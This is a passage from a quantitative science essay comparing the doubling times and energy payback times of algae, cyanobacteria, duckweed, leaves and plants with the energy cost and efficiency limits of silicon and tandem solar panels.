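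Biologists usually measure light by counting PAR photons, in micromoles (µmol) per square metre per second. Full midday sun is about 2,000 µmol. The record culture received 1,500, but its lamps stayed on day and night. Over 24 hours they supplied 130 moles of photons per square metre, more than twice the roughly 60 that fall on a desert site in Arizona on a June day.

The marine green alga *Picochlorum celeri* grows nearly as fast. *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* (Krishnan, Likhogrud and colleagues, 2021) reports growth rates for dilute flasks at eight temperatures. Growth was fastest at 35 °C, with a specific growth rate of 6.75 per day, or a doubling time of 2.5 hours. At 13 °C the rate was only 0.45 per day, a doubling time of a day and a half. The researchers measured these rates only while the lights were on, so a culture that spends half of each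 day in the dark would average about half the rate.

These strains are exceptional. According to Burnap (2015), in *Systems and Photosystems*, the fast cyanobacteria that laboratories commonly use double every 3 to 6 hours, and many others double about once a day.

Duckweeds are the fastest-growing flowering plants. Each is little more than a floating green disc a few millimetres across that buds off copies of itself. *Relative in vitro growth rates of duckweeds (Lemnaceae)* (Ziegler, Adelmann and colleagues, 2015) reports doubling times of 1.34 to 4.54 days for 39 clones from 13 species grown under the same conditions. One clone of *Wolffia microscopica*, a rootless duckweed, has doubled faster, in 29 hours, though its speed depends strongly on the nutrient solution. *Comparative Transcriptomic and Physiological Profiling Reveals Species-Associated Differences Across Five Duckweed Species*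 (2026) gives a range of 24 to 48 hours under optimal conditions, so doubling in about a day is the best case for duckweed.

Growth can be much slower in ordinary laboratory conditions. *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions* (2026) reports doubling times, based on frond size, from 4.6 days for *Wolffia globosa* to 28 days for the slowest species. Other researchers have grown four clones of *W. globosa* with doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 days.

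Crop seedlings in good conditions typically grow at 0.15 to 0.3 per day, so they double in roughly two to five days. They slow down once their leaves overlap. Krishnan and colleagues cite a peak growth of 32 grams of dry matter per square metre per day for maize. At that pace, a maize crop that weighs 1 kilogram per square metre would need about a month to double.

| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
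|---|---|---|
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 | 42 °C, 1,500 µmol constant light, 5% CO2 | 1.5 hours |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 | 41 °C, 500 µmol constant light, 3% CO2 | 1.9 hours |
| *Picochlorum celeri* | 33 °C, 900 µmol constant light, dilute | 2.1 hours |
| *Picochlorum celeri* | 35 °C, 480 µmol, dilute, lit hours only | 2.5 hours |
| Many cyanobacteria | Good laboratory conditions | about 1 day |
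| *Wolffia microscopica* (duckweed) | Best nutrient solution | 29 hours |
| 39 duckweed clones | Standard laboratory conditions | 1.34–4.54 days |
| Crop seedlings | Good conditions, uncrowded | about 2–5 days |
| Maize at 1 kg per m² | Field, peak season | about a month |

### Limits from machinery and from light

A cell can't double faster than its chemistry allows, however much energy it has. Mehta and Kondev estimate the minimum doubling time from the ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. The proteins in one ribosome contain about 7,400 links between amino acids, and the fastest known ribosomes make about 20 links a second, so a ribosome needs at least six minutes to copy its own protein. The fastest bacterium on record, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in about ten minutes. The six-minute estimate depends on the measured speed of ribosomes. When Mehta and Kondev calculate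 that speed from physical constants alone, the minimum time ranges from ten seconds to thousands of years, because the result is extremely sensitive to the energy barrier of the reaction.

When energy is scarce, the payback formula applies instead. Mehta and Kondev, whose examples live on dissolved chemicals rather than light, calculate a doubling time of about 42 days for bacteria that feed on nitrite.

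Even in abundant light, the fastest-growing photosynthetic cells take about nine times as long to double as *Vibrio natriegens*. Burnap attributes this to lack of space, because the inside of a cell is so densely packed with protein that more of one kind leaves less room for others. Photosynthetic cells must fit in photosynthetic membranes and large amounts of the slow enzyme Rubisco. They therefore have less space for ribosomes, and bacteria grow in proportion to how many ribosomes they have.

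Burnap offers this as a hypothesis, based largely on experiments with bacteria that don't photosynthesise. Later measurements on the cyanobacterium *Synechocystis* fit it. *Quantitative insights into the cyanobacterial cell economy* reports that, as light and growth rate rose, the cells made more protein-building machinery and less light-harvesting equipment. Competition for space would produce this shift, but the shift doesn't prove that space sets the maximum growth rate.

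UTEX 2973 has a slower-growing close relative, PCC 7942. Their genomes differ at only 55 single letters and in two larger rearrangements. Ungerer and colleagues found that the strains grow at similar rates in light of 400 µmol. Brighter light damages PCC 7942 and slows its growth, so its best doubling time is 4.9 hours. UTEX 2973 grows faster as light increases up to 1,500 µmol, and it tolerates 2,400 µmol, which is brighter than sunlight.

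The researchers traced the difference to the chain of proteins that carries electrons between the two photosystems. Both strains have the same capacity at the start of the chain, but UTEX 2973 has about 1.6 times as much of the photosystem at the end and 1.5 to 2.4 times as much of the carriers in between. The extra photosystems and carriers double the rate of photosynthesis in bright light but raise it by only 24 percent in dim light, where the supply of photons is the main limit.

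The record doubling times therefore reflect the machinery limit. Researchers reach it by keeping a culture so thin that every cell is brightly lit, but few cultures stay that thin for long.

### Self-shading

In one of the 2015 experiments, a culture of UTEX 2973 grew from 0.13 to 0.87 grams of dry cells per litre in 16 hours, which is 2.7 doublings. At the record rate of one doubling every 1.9 hours, it would have doubled more than eight times and reached 45 grams per litre.

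The light could not have supplied that much growth. Lamps at 500 µmol per square metre per second deliver about 108 W of PAR per square metre, or 6.2 MJ in 16 hours. At 20 kJ per gram, the 45 grams of cells in each litre would contain 0.9 MJ. If the cells had stored all the light energy, they could have filled a layer of culture 7 millimetres thick. If they had stored a more realistic 10 percent, the layer would have been less than a millimetre thick. Laboratory cultures are normally centimetres thick, so exponential growth had to end within hours.

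It is harder to say how much of the actual shortfall was due to shading, because the published figures don't include the light inside the vessel. The growth rate suggests that shading played a part, though. The culture gained 0.74 grams per litre in 16 hours, equivalent to 1.1 grams per litre per day. Ungerer and colleagues later measured the same rate in UTEX 2973 once it had stopped growing exponentially and was adding a constant amount each day. The 2015 culture was probably growing this way for most of the 16 hours.

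The later experiment also shows that each doubling takes longer than the last when a culture grows by a constant amount each day. The reported glycogen (a storage sugar) implies about 1.1 grams of cells per litre after one day, 2.1 after two and 3.1 after three. The culture nearly doubled during the second day but grew by only about half during the third.

A nutrient may also have been running low by then. Glycogen made up less than 1 percent of the cells during fast growth but 33 percent after two days, and cells short only of light would have little sugar to store. Glycogen was still scarce in the first 16 hours, so shading is the best explanation for the early slowdown.

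*Transition from exponential to linear photoautotrophic growth changes the physiology of Synechocystis* (Schuurmans, Matthijs and Hellingwerf, 2017) tested the effect of shading directly. The researchers grew some cultures under a constant 30 µmol, about 1.5 percent of full sun, and others under lamps they turned up in steps as the cells multiplied. Growth under constant light changed from exponential to linear. Growth under rising light stayed exponential until the researchers cut off the CO2, and then both sets of cultures soon stopped growing. The amounts of photosystems and Rubisco in the cells barely changed between the exponential and linear phases, so a loss of these components doesn't explain the slowdown.

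This experiment used one species in dim light, and the density at which growth turns linear depends on the brightness of the light and the depth of the culture. The mechanism is general, however. Faizi and Steuer (2019), in *Optimal proteome allocation strategies for phototrophic growth in a light-limited chemostat*, model it with the standard law of light absorption. Leaving out the cloudiness of the water itself, the light at depth z is

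I(z) = I₀ × exp(−a × ρ × z)

where I₀ is the light at the surface, ρ the density of cells and a how strongly they absorb. In a well-mixed culture, each cell moves between bright and dark water. Faizi and Steuer show that such a culture grows as if every cell received the average light. Over a total depth d, the density times the depth is the standing biomass B, and the average is

I_avg = I₀ × (1 − exp(−a × B)) / (a × B)

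While the biomass B is small, the average light is close to I₀, and adding cells barely reduces the light each one gets. Once the culture absorbs nearly all the light, the average becomes I₀ / (a × B). Doubling the biomass then halves the light per cell and roughly halves the growth per cell, so total growth stays about the same.

Crowding also has a benefit in Faizi and Steuer's model, where a dense, rapidly mixed culture spreads strong light over so many cells that the damage from excess light largely disappears. A dense pond is therefore better for producing the most biomass per square metre, although a dilute culture is better for achieving a record doubling time.

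### A pond in Arizona

The *Picochlorum* trial lets us compare the same alga in flasks and in ponds. Krishnan and colleagues ran three outdoor ponds in Mesa, Arizona. Each covered 4.2 square metres and held 820 litres of salt water about 20 centimetres deep. Paddle wheels kept the water moving, and valves supplied CO2 as needed. The ponds produced an average of 31.2 grams of algae per square metre per day from June to September 2020, and 35.8 in August. These were the highest figures the test site had recorded.

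The growth rate follows from the harvest schedule. Workers removed about 80 percent of the water every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and refilled the ponds with fresh medium. To keep the ponds going for months, the cells in the remaining fifth had to multiply fivefold before the next harvest. That takes 2.3 doublings, or 7.0 a week with three harvests. The cells therefore doubled about once a day, an average specific growth rate of 0.69 per day.

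The standing biomass can also be estimated from the harvest schedule. At 31.2 grams per square metre a day, a pond produced 218 grams per square metre each week, or 73 per harvest. If each harvest removed 80 percent of the biomass, the pond held about 91 grams per square metre before a typical harvest and 18 after it. Assuming steady production and allowing for the longer gap over the weekend, the standing biomass averaged about 56 grams per square metre over the week, or 0.29 grams per litre.

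The doubling time changed greatly between harvests. The table follows a pond from Friday's harvest to Monday's.

| Day after harvest | Biomass at start (g per m²) | Biomass at end (g per m²) | Doubling time that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 47 | 15 hours |
| 2 | 47 | 78 | 33 hours |
| 3 | 78 | 109 | 50 hours |

Even averaged over the week, the algae in the pond grew at only a tenth of the laboratory maximum of 6.75 per day. Night and cooler water explain part of the gap. The laboratory rate covers only lit hours, and summer days in Arizona have about 13.5 of them, which accounts for a factor of 1.8. The pond water was also often cooler than 35 °C. At 29 °C the algae in flasks grew at 5.3 per day, which accounts for a further factor of 1.3. Shading probably explains most of the remaining factor of about four.

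The researchers also grew dense cultures indoors, under lamps that imitated a clear day in May. At a steady 33 °C, an ideal temperature for this alga, the cultures produced 45 grams per square metre per day. Equipment replaced 60 percent of the culture each morning, so the cells had to grow 2.5-fold each day. They therefore doubled every 18 hours, even though the alga is one of the fastest-growing known.

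**Efficiency.** Krishnan and colleagues assume that the algae contain 23 kilojoules per gram, so August's production stored 0.82 MJ per square metre per day. They calculate an efficiency of 7.7 percent of PAR, which implies about 49 moles of photons, or 10.7 MJ of PAR, a day. That is 3.8 percent of all sunlight, less than half the theoretical ceiling for algae with ample CO2. June was brighter, with about 60 moles of photons a day, but the ponds produced only 27.1 grams per square metre per day. By the same calculation, their efficiency was about 4.8 percent of PAR, or 2.4 percent of all sunlight. The researchers point to cold nights as a cause, when the water fell to about 18 °C. Cool mornings slow the cells and make them more prone to light damage.

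These are summer results from small ponds, and they don't account for the energy used to mix the water and supply CO2. Production fell in October as the weather cooled. A shorter trial in 2019 averaged only 21 grams per square metre per day, possibly because the water contained too little nitrogen. But other species have achieved yields similar to those in the 2020 trial. The best outdoor runs that Krishnan and colleagues list, from Hawaii, California, Israel and Arizona, mostly averaged 25 to 32 grams per square metre per day over a month or more. One reached 37.5, but later work failed to reproduce it.

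Maize at its peak produces 32 grams of biomass per square metre per day, about the same as the Arizona ponds. The two collect light at a similar rate, but the alga doubles in a day and the maize in a month because the pond holds about 56 grams of biomass per square metre and the field perhaps 1,000.

### From exponential to linear growth

Faizi and Steuer's average light leads to a simple curve for the whole life of a culture. Suppose that growth per cell is proportional to the average light. Then the standing biomass B grows at

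dB/dt = P × (1 − exp(−B / B*))

Here P is the areal productivity of a culture dense enough to absorb all the light, and B* is P divided by the specific growth rate of a very thin culture. The biomass grows exponentially at the thin-culture rate when B is far below B*, and increases by P every day when B is far above it.

For *Picochlorum*, P is 31.2 grams per square metre per day and the thin-culture rate is 6.75 per day, so B* is 4.6 grams per square metre. In a pond 20 centimetres deep, that is 0.02 grams per litre, about a quarter of the concentration in the Arizona ponds just after a harvest. The next table starts from 0.1 grams per square metre and ignores nights.

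| Standing biomass (g per m²) | Growth rate per day | Doubling time | Time since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 2.5 hours | 0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 2.7 hours | 9 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6 hours | 21 hours |
| 50 | 0.62 | 27 hours | 2.2 days |
| 100 | 0.31 | 2.2 days | 3.8 days |
| 200 | 0.16 | 4.4 days | 7.0 days |

The culture grows a hundredfold in the first 21 hours, but the next tenfold increase takes almost three days. Another would take a month, but real cultures run out of nutrients first, or become so dense that respiration uses up what the cells gain from light.

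The curve is a simplification, because growth stops being proportional to light when the light is strong, but its two ends are based on measurements. At the dense end, the growth rate is P / B, which is the payback formula again. P is η × S divided by the energy in a gram of biomass, so the rate equals η × S divided by the energy in the biomass on each square metre, or 1/T. At the thin end, a culture grows more slowly than the formula predicts for a collector that takes so little material and energy to build, because the cell's machinery limits the growth rate.

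On the linear part of the growth curve, faster cellular machinery makes little difference. LaPanse, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Proximate biomass characterization of the high productivity marine microalga Picochlorum celeri TG2*, gave the alga a fifth of its usual nitrogen, which cells need to make protein and chlorophyll. Carbohydrate rose from about 12 percent of the biomass to about half. The culture still produced 36 grams per square metre per day, not far below the 45 grams that well-fed cultures produced in similar equipment. However, much of the new biomass was stored sugar, which can't collect light or make more cells, so a pond that doubles its mass this way has not fully copied itself.

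A crowded culture can return to exponential growth only by spreading out. The Arizona workers made room within a fixed area by throwing away four-fifths of the cells three times a week. If they had moved those cells into new ponds instead, the total area would have grown fivefold at each harvest and 125-fold each week. Starting from 4.2 square metres, the ponds would have covered about 1,000 square kilometres in four weeks. Duckweed spreads without help because each new frond floats onto open water beside its parent. It can keep doubling until the fronds cover the surface. After that, its growth depends on the area of the pond and the efficiency of the leaves, rather than on how quickly a single frond can divide.

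## Why a leaf repays its own cost within days

Duckweed and algae double quickly because a frond or a cell takes very little energy to build, and the leaves of ordinary plants take nearly as little. In good light, a thin leaf can collect enough energy in a few days to build another leaf. Botanists have calculated such payback times since at least the 1950s. They use the payback formula with sugar in place of electricity, dividing the sugar it takes to build a leaf by the sugar the leaf supplies each day.

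### The sugar cost of a leaf

Plants make nearly all their materials from glucose, so botanists measure the cost of a leaf in glucose. In *Construction costs, chemical composition and payback time of high- and low-irradiance leaves*, Poorter, Pepin and colleagues (2006) define construction cost as the grams of glucose a plant needs to make one gram of dry tissue. Part of the glucose becomes tissue, and the rest supplies the energy to build it.

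How much glucose a leaf takes to build depends on what it contains. Making a gram of protein, fat, lignin (which stiffens wood) or soluble phenolics (some of which block ultraviolet light) takes 2 to 3 grams of glucose. A gram of cellulose, starch or sugar takes close to 1 gram. Minerals take none beyond what roots use for energy to absorb them.

Measuring every compound is slow, so botanists often use a shortcut that needs only three numbers: the carbon share of the organic matter (c), the mineral share of the dry mass (m) and the share of nitrogen held in organic compounds (n).

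cost = (5.08c − 1.04) × (1 − m) + 5.2n

Tissue rich in carbon holds more energy and takes more glucose to make. The formula's last term accounts for the energy a plant spends turning nitrate into the form of nitrogen found in proteins. Poorter and colleagues grew laboratory plants in bright light, with leaves that contained 39.6 percent carbon and 12.8 percent minerals. Pons and Poorter measured about 4.8 percent organic nitrogen in the leaves of similar plants (*The effect of irradiance on the carbon balance and tissue characteristics*, 2014). With these values, the formula gives 1.35 grams of glucose per gram of leaf, close to the average of 1.36 that Poorter and colleagues report.

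The cost per gram varies little, from about 1.2 to 1.8 across nearly all leaves. *Why does Daphne pseudomezereum drop its leaves in the summer?*, a paper on a forest shrub, gives a typical value of 1.5.

The cost of a square metre of leaf depends mostly on its mass, because leaves differ far more in mass per square metre than in cost per gram. *Differences in growth-economics of fast vs. slow growing grass species* reports 10 grams per square metre in a fast-growing brome grass and 52 in a slow-growing relative. Wild herbs in China average 80 to 124 grams, depending on how dry the region is (*Context-Dependency in Relationships Between Herbaceous Plant Leaf Traits and Abiotic Factors*). Pressed museum specimens, most of them from forests, suggest medians of 146 to 205 grams for the world's main types of vegetation (*Automated extraction of leaf mass per area from digitized herbarium specimens*).

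### Payback times in forests and growth cabinets

Poorter and colleagues calculated payback times for plants in three settings. In a Swiss forest, they used a crane to reach the topmost and most shaded leaves of ten species of mature tree. In French Guiana, they compared two species of rainforest tree growing in small gaps or under the closed canopy. In growth cabinets, they raised six herbs and four woody species in nutrient solution, half of them in bright light and half under shade cloth.

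The researchers measured how fast the leaves took up CO2 at different light levels and how much they respired in the dark. From these measurements and light records, they estimated each leaf's daily sugar surplus, then divided the leaf's construction cost by that surplus to get the payback time. They calculated the payback time in two ways and kept the longer result.

| Leaves | Light (moles of PAR photons per m² per day) | Leaf mass (g per m²) | Average payback time (days) |
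|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cabinet, bright | 39.6 | 45 | 2.8 |
| Growth cabinet, shaded | 7.9 | 22 | 5.0 |
| Swiss forest, treetops | 26.3 | 122 | 16 |
| Swiss forest, most shaded | 4.1 | 54 | 56 |
| Rainforest, gaps | 9.0 | 58 | 26 |
| Rainforest, under canopy | 3.5 | 44 | 40 |

The payback times for the Swiss forest cover only its broadleaved trees, while the leaf masses also include conifers. Payback times for individual species were 2 to 4 days in the bright cabinets and 20 to 80 days in the deepest forest shade. Even the slowest leaves reached payback in less than half their lifespan.

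Growth measurements support the shortest of these figures. In an earlier growth-cabinet experiment, Poorter calculated payback times of 1.5 to 3.5 days, and the plants gained mass at very nearly the rate those times implied.

Shaded leaves keep their payback times down mainly by being thinner and less dense. A leaf's photosynthesis depends on its area and its construction cost depends on its mass, so a leaf with half the light and twice the area per gram has the same payback time. The most shaded Swiss leaves received about a sixth of the light at the treetops but had only 2.3 times the area per gram, so their payback time was 3.5 times as long. Poorter and colleagues compared the effects of different traits by taking an average shade leaf and replacing its traits one at a time with those of a sun leaf. Using the sun leaf's area per gram added 39 days to the payback time in the Swiss forest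 and 5 days in each of the other settings. Changing the construction cost per gram or the respiration rate made almost no difference.

That test explains the gap between sun and shade leaves, but other traits matter when comparing habitats. The shaded cabinet plants and the trees in rainforest gaps received similar amounts of light, yet the trees took five times as long to repay their leaves. The cabinet leaves were thinner, and their maximum rate of photosynthesis per gram was about five to seven times that of forest leaves. Poorter and colleagues think that ample water and nutrients, and perhaps the lack of wind, explain the cabinet plants' advantage.

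A newer study of mature trees, *Similar Relative Carbon Costs for Construction and Storage* (Zahnd, Zehnder and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect of shade. It took place in another Swiss forest, where the canopy was more open and shaded beech leaves still received about 30 percent of the light at the top. Broadleaved trees recovered the carbon in their leaves in about 20 to 30 days, and in seven of the nine species sun and shade leaves took about the same time. Shaded beech and hornbeam leaves took less than a third as long as earlier estimates. Zahnd and colleagues suggest that leaves can fully compensate for shade until the light falls below about 30 percent. The payback times would be somewhat longer if they included the sugar burned to build the leaf.

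Leaves that last for years take more resources to build and have longer payback times. Zahnd and colleagues found payback times of up to 400 days for young conifer branches, whose needles live for more than 1,000 days. The *Daphne* study estimates an average of 46 days for deciduous leaves and 219 for evergreen ones. Extra mass accounts for much of the difference in the resources needed. In oaks, the fibres of evergreen leaves take fewer resources per gram to build than those of deciduous leaves, but the evergreen leaves still take more overall because they contain much more structural material per square metre (*Beyond leaf mass per area*).

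### The energy budget of a thin leaf

A calculation in energy units gives a similar result to the sugar accounts. Suppose a leaf weighs 50 grams per square metre. Yan, Xu and He (2018), in *Variation in the calorific values of different plants organs in China*, found that burning dry leaves releases an average of 17.3 kilojoules (kJ) per gram in forest herbs and 19.7 in trees. At 18 kJ per gram, a square metre of leaf contains 0.9 MJ.

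Building the leaf takes more energy than it ends up containing. A gram of glucose holds about 15.6 kJ, so the 1.36 grams used to build each gram of leaf supply 21.2 kJ, or 1.06 MJ per square metre. *Dominant Species in Subtropical Forests Could Decrease Photosynthetic N Allocation to Carboxylation* estimates costs by assuming that tissue keeps 89 percent of the energy in the sugar used to build it, which would give a similar cost of 1.01 MJ per square metre.

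| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf mass | 50 g per m² | Rounded up from a measured average of 45 |
| Energy in the leaf | 18 kJ per g | Between the measured averages for herbs and trees |
| Glucose cost | 1.36 g per g | Calculated from measured leaf chemistry |
| Sunlight | 20 MJ per m² per day | Assumed, a bright day |
| Share stored as sugar | 2–4% | Assumed, after the leaf's own respiration |
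| Daily sugar surplus | 0.4–0.8 MJ per m² | Estimated |
| Payback time | 1.3–2.7 days | Estimated |

Efficiency here means the share of sunlight stored as spare sugar, before the plant builds anything with it. Efficiencies are usually given for finished biomass instead, and with those the leaf has to recover only the 0.9 MJ in its tissue.

The estimate is slightly shorter than the 2.8 days from the bright growth cabinets. Natural sunlight with as many PAR photons as the cabinet lamps supplied would carry about 17.8 MJ a day. At 45 grams per square metre, the leaves take about 0.95 MJ to build, so recovering that energy in 2.8 days means storing about 1.9 percent of the sunlight, just below the assumed range. An efficiency this low is plausible under constant strong light, which is brighter than most leaves can use fully. Yearly average sunlight is also below 20 MJ a day, even at a sunny site,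 and would lengthen the estimate by about 15 percent.

### Stems, roots and whole plants

A leaf can't live alone. It needs roots for water and minerals, and usually a stem to hold it above its neighbours. Both take sugar to build, and neither collects much light. Botanists account for them with a growth equation, which Pons and Poorter write in terms of carbon:

growth rate = [A × (1 − r) / C] × s × f

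A is the carbon that a square metre of leaf fixes in a day, r is the share of that carbon that the whole plant respires, and C is the carbon in a gram of plant. The part in brackets is the daily gain in dry mass per square metre of leaf. The other two terms are s, the area of a gram of leaf, and f, the share of the plant's mass that is leaf. Together they give the leaf area per gram of plant.

If stems and roots take as much energy to build per gram as leaves, the plant's payback time is the leaf's payback time divided by f, the fraction of the plant's mass that is leaf. A plant that is half leaf therefore takes at least twice as long to double as a leaf that could copy itself.

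Leaves make up a smaller share of a plant's mass as it grows. *How does biomass distribution change with size and differ among species?* (Poorter, Jagodzinski and colleagues, 2015) compiled about 11,000 records from some 1,200 species. The last column of the table below combines its averages with the thin leaf from the previous calculation, at 3 percent efficiency.

| Plant | Leaves | Stems | Roots | Estimated doubling time |
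|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duckweed (assumed to be all leaf) | about 100% | – | – | 1.2 days |
| Small plants | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2.4 days |
| Plants weighing 100 g | 30% | 40% | 30% | 4.1 days |
| Very large trees | 1.5% | 80% | 20% | 82 days |

These estimates are minimum times, because they assume every leaf is in full light and leave out respiration by stems and roots. They work reasonably well for small plants. In the brightest light Pons and Poorter used, three sun-loving herbs grew at an average of 0.35 per day and two shade-tolerant ones at 0.24, or doubling times of 2.0 and 2.8 days.

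The estimate is far too short for trees. If the large tree's leaves are as heavy as those in the Swiss treetops and take as many resources to build, its doubling time rises from 82 days to about 230, even without counting winter, shading or the upkeep of living wood. As crops grow, they also put more of their mass into stems, which slows their growth further once their leaves overlap.

*Leaf Longevity as a Normalization Constant in Allometric Predictions of Plant Production* describes a theoretical model which predicts that growth per unit of mass falls with the fourth root of plant mass. A plant 16 times as heavy would grow half as fast per unit of mass. The 2015 survey doesn't support a fixed rule for how plants divide their mass. In small plants, leaf mass grew in proportion to stem mass, but in the largest trees a 1 percent increase in stem mass came with only about 0.6 percent more leaf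 mass.

Thin leaves speed up growth most when plants are small or light is scarce. Pons and Poorter found that in dim light, differences in leaf area per gram explained most of the variation in growth between their herbs, while in bright light the daily gain per square metre of leaf mattered more. *Net Assimilation Rate Determines the Growth Rates of 14 Species* found that this gain also determined growth in subtropical trees. Adult trees with thin leaves rarely grow faster than others. *Leaf:wood allometry and functional traits together explain substantial growth rate variation* suggests this may be because trees with heavier, longer-lived leaves can build up a larger canopy over the years.

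Duckweed avoids most of these costs. It has no true stem, and water holds it up. *Lemna gibba Clones Show Differences in Phenotypic Responses to the Light Environment* describes a frond as containing all the plant's photosynthetic and reproductive parts. Each frond lives about a month and produces 10 to 15 daughter fronds, or one every two to three days. The daughters start budding while still attached. If they began budding immediately, the population would double every 1.4 to 2.1 days.

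Single-celled algae go further, since each cell collects light, absorbs its own nutrients and divides. The cells still contain parts that don't collect light, such as the machinery that makes protein, but they need no wood or vessels to carry water and sugar over long distances. The ponds in Arizona held an average of 56 grams of algae per square metre, about the same as a thin leaf of that area. They produced 31 grams per square metre a day, and the leaf in the calculation could supply sugar for about 28. So a pond of algae is roughly equivalent to a single layer of leaf without the rest of the plant.

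### What makes living collectors cheap

A leaf takes far less energy to make than a solar panel of the same area, mainly because it is so thin. A solar installation with a one-year payback time at a sunny site has an embodied energy of about 1,260 MJ per square metre, nearly 1,200 times that of the thin leaf. A typical glass-covered panel weighs about 10 kilograms per square metre without its mounting, or 200 times as much as the leaf. Mass therefore accounts for a factor of at least 200, leaving a factor of six at most for the energy used per kilogram. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts electricity and the other the energy in sugar, but the gap in mass is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion. Thin-film panels should have shorter payback times for the same reason.

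Making a kilogram of dry leaf takes about 21 MJ of sugar energy, similar to the roughly 20 MJ needed to make a kilogram of steel from ore. A plant has to remove oxygen from carbon dioxide, much as a steelworks removes it from iron ore. About 85 percent of the sugar energy used to make a leaf stays in it as chemical energy, which is why leaves burn.

Plants get most of their mass from carbon dioxide and water, which reach them without digging or crushing. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 420 parts per million of air, but the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to separate it is about 19 kJ per mole, 4 percent of the 477 kJ that the plant stores when it turns that mole into sugar. To make 28 grams of new tissue a day, a square metre of leaf needs the carbon dioxide in about 53 cubic metres of air, which a light wind provides.

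Industry gets most of its materials from solid rock. Most copper ore contains less than 1 percent copper, so a mine must dig and crush more than 100 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of metal, and then separate the copper chemically. Plants don't have to do this work, because weathering slowly dissolves minerals out of rock and roots collect them from the soil.

Plants can take up dissolved minerals with little energy only where the minerals are plentiful. The herbs with payback times of a few days grew in nutrient solution, and those times leave out the energy used to make the nutrients. For nitrogen the omission is small, because making ammonia fertiliser for a kilogram of nitrogen-rich leaf takes about 2 MJ, less than a tenth of the energy needed to make the leaf itself. A shortage of nutrients has a larger effect, because plants respond by growing more roots. In Pons and Poorter's experiments,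 roots respired 2.9 times as much as shoots per gram, so a plant with more roots has less sugar left for growth.

Enzymes build a leaf at the temperature of the surrounding air, while making glass and refining silicon for solar panels takes temperatures well above 1,000 °C, and much of that heat escapes. Cells also assemble their parts where they will use them, so they need little energy for transport or cutting and waste little material. They still have some losses, mainly the 15 percent or so of the sugar's energy that doesn't end up in the leaf.

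A thin, delicate leaf can keep working without a thick protective cover because its cells constantly replace their proteins and maintain their balance of salts. Respiration powers this upkeep as well as growth, and it used about 30 percent of the sugar in the herbs Pons and Poorter studied, over a wide range of light levels.

A leaf also doesn't need to last for decades, as a solar panel does, because extending a lifetime that is already many times the payback time hardly shortens the doubling time. Suppose a duckweed frond has a payback time of 2 days and lives for 30 days. Fronds that never died would multiply faster only if each took less than about 7 percent more energy to build.

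## Solar panels: efficiency, and the energy needed to make them

Per square metre, a solar panel delivers several times as much energy as a leaf can store, but takes more than a thousand times as much energy to make. The efficiency of silicon panels is close to its physical limit, while the energy needed to make them has fallen steeply and could fall much further. Most published energy payback times are now about a year or less. However, the usual accounting method gives a shorter time than a system powered only by its own panels would need.

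### How a solar cell turns light into current

An electron in a silicon crystal normally stays in the bonds between atoms. A photon can knock it loose, leaving a vacancy called a hole, which behaves like a positive charge. Both the electron and the hole can then move through the crystal. The minimum energy needed to free an electron is called the band gap, and in silicon it is 1.12 electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt. Photons with wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres carry less energy than the band gap and pass through the silicon.

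Free electrons soon fall back into holes unless something separates the two. Manufacturers therefore add different impurities to the two sides of a silicon wafer, so that electrons leave easily through one side and holes through the other. The boundary between the two kinds of silicon is called the junction. If a wire connects the two sides, electrons flow through it to rejoin the holes and can power a device on the way.

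A photon normally frees one electron, however much energy the photon carries. The electron loses any energy above silicon's band gap as heat almost at once. Silicon therefore keeps only 41 percent of the energy of a blue photon at 450 nanometres (2.76 eV), but 90 percent of the energy of an infrared photon at 1,000 nanometres. Chlorophyll loses the extra energy of blue light in the same way.

The cell can't deliver the full 1.12 volts either. Any material that absorbs light also emits it, because some electrons drop back into holes and give off photons. This happens more often as the voltage rises. In a perfect silicon cell at about 0.87 volts, electrons would drop back as fast as sunlight freed them, leaving no current. That cell would deliver the most power at a little under 0.8 volts. Silicon also loses energy because an electron that drops back can pass its energy to another electron,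 which turns it into heat.

| Stage | Energy left, from 100 units of sunlight |
|---|---|
| Photons that silicon can absorb | about 81 |
| After surplus photon energy becomes heat | about 49 |
| After the light that a perfect cell must emit | about 33 |
| After electrons pass energy to one another (silicon's limit) | 29.4 |
| Best large silicon cell, 2026 | 28.1 |
| Best large silicon module, 2026 | 26.4 |
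| Typical commercial module, 2026 | just under 25 |

*Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* cites the research behind the 29.4 percent limit. Other single-junction materials can't do much better, because a narrower band gap lets a cell absorb more photons but lowers its voltage, and a wider one does the reverse. Blankenship and colleagues put the best compromise, called the Shockley–Queisser limit, at about 32 percent in ordinary sunlight. LONGi (2026), a Chinese panel manufacturer, gives 33.7 percent for the same limit. The figure depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

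A solar cell that absorbed only the light chlorophyll can use, up to 700 nanometres, could in theory still be more than 25 percent efficient. The narrow range of usable light therefore explains only a small part of the efficiency gap between plants and panels. Most of the gap comes from the chemistry that turns light into sugar and from leaves saturating in bright light.

### Stacked junctions and the records of 2026

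Two stacked cells with different band gaps waste less energy than a single cell. The top cell has the wider gap, so it turns blue and green light into current at a high voltage. Red and infrared light pass through to the bottom cell, which has a narrower gap. With a gap of 1.7 eV, the top cell keeps 62 percent of the energy of a 450-nanometre blue photon.

Silicon works well as the bottom cell. For the top cell, manufacturers are developing perovskites, a family of crystals that usually contain lead together with iodine or bromine. Changing their composition changes the band gap. Perovskites absorb light so strongly that the layer can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. LONGi gives a theoretical efficiency limit of 43 percent for this silicon–perovskite pair. The two cells usually form a single circuit, so the same current must flow through both, and the cell that generates less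 current limits the output of the stack.

More elaborate designs, such as stacks of many junctions and cells that collect electrons before they lose their surplus energy, have a higher thermodynamic limit, 66 percent in ordinary sunlight, according to Blankenship and colleagues. Philipps and Warmuth report that cells under lenses that concentrate the light have reached 47.6 percent efficiency.

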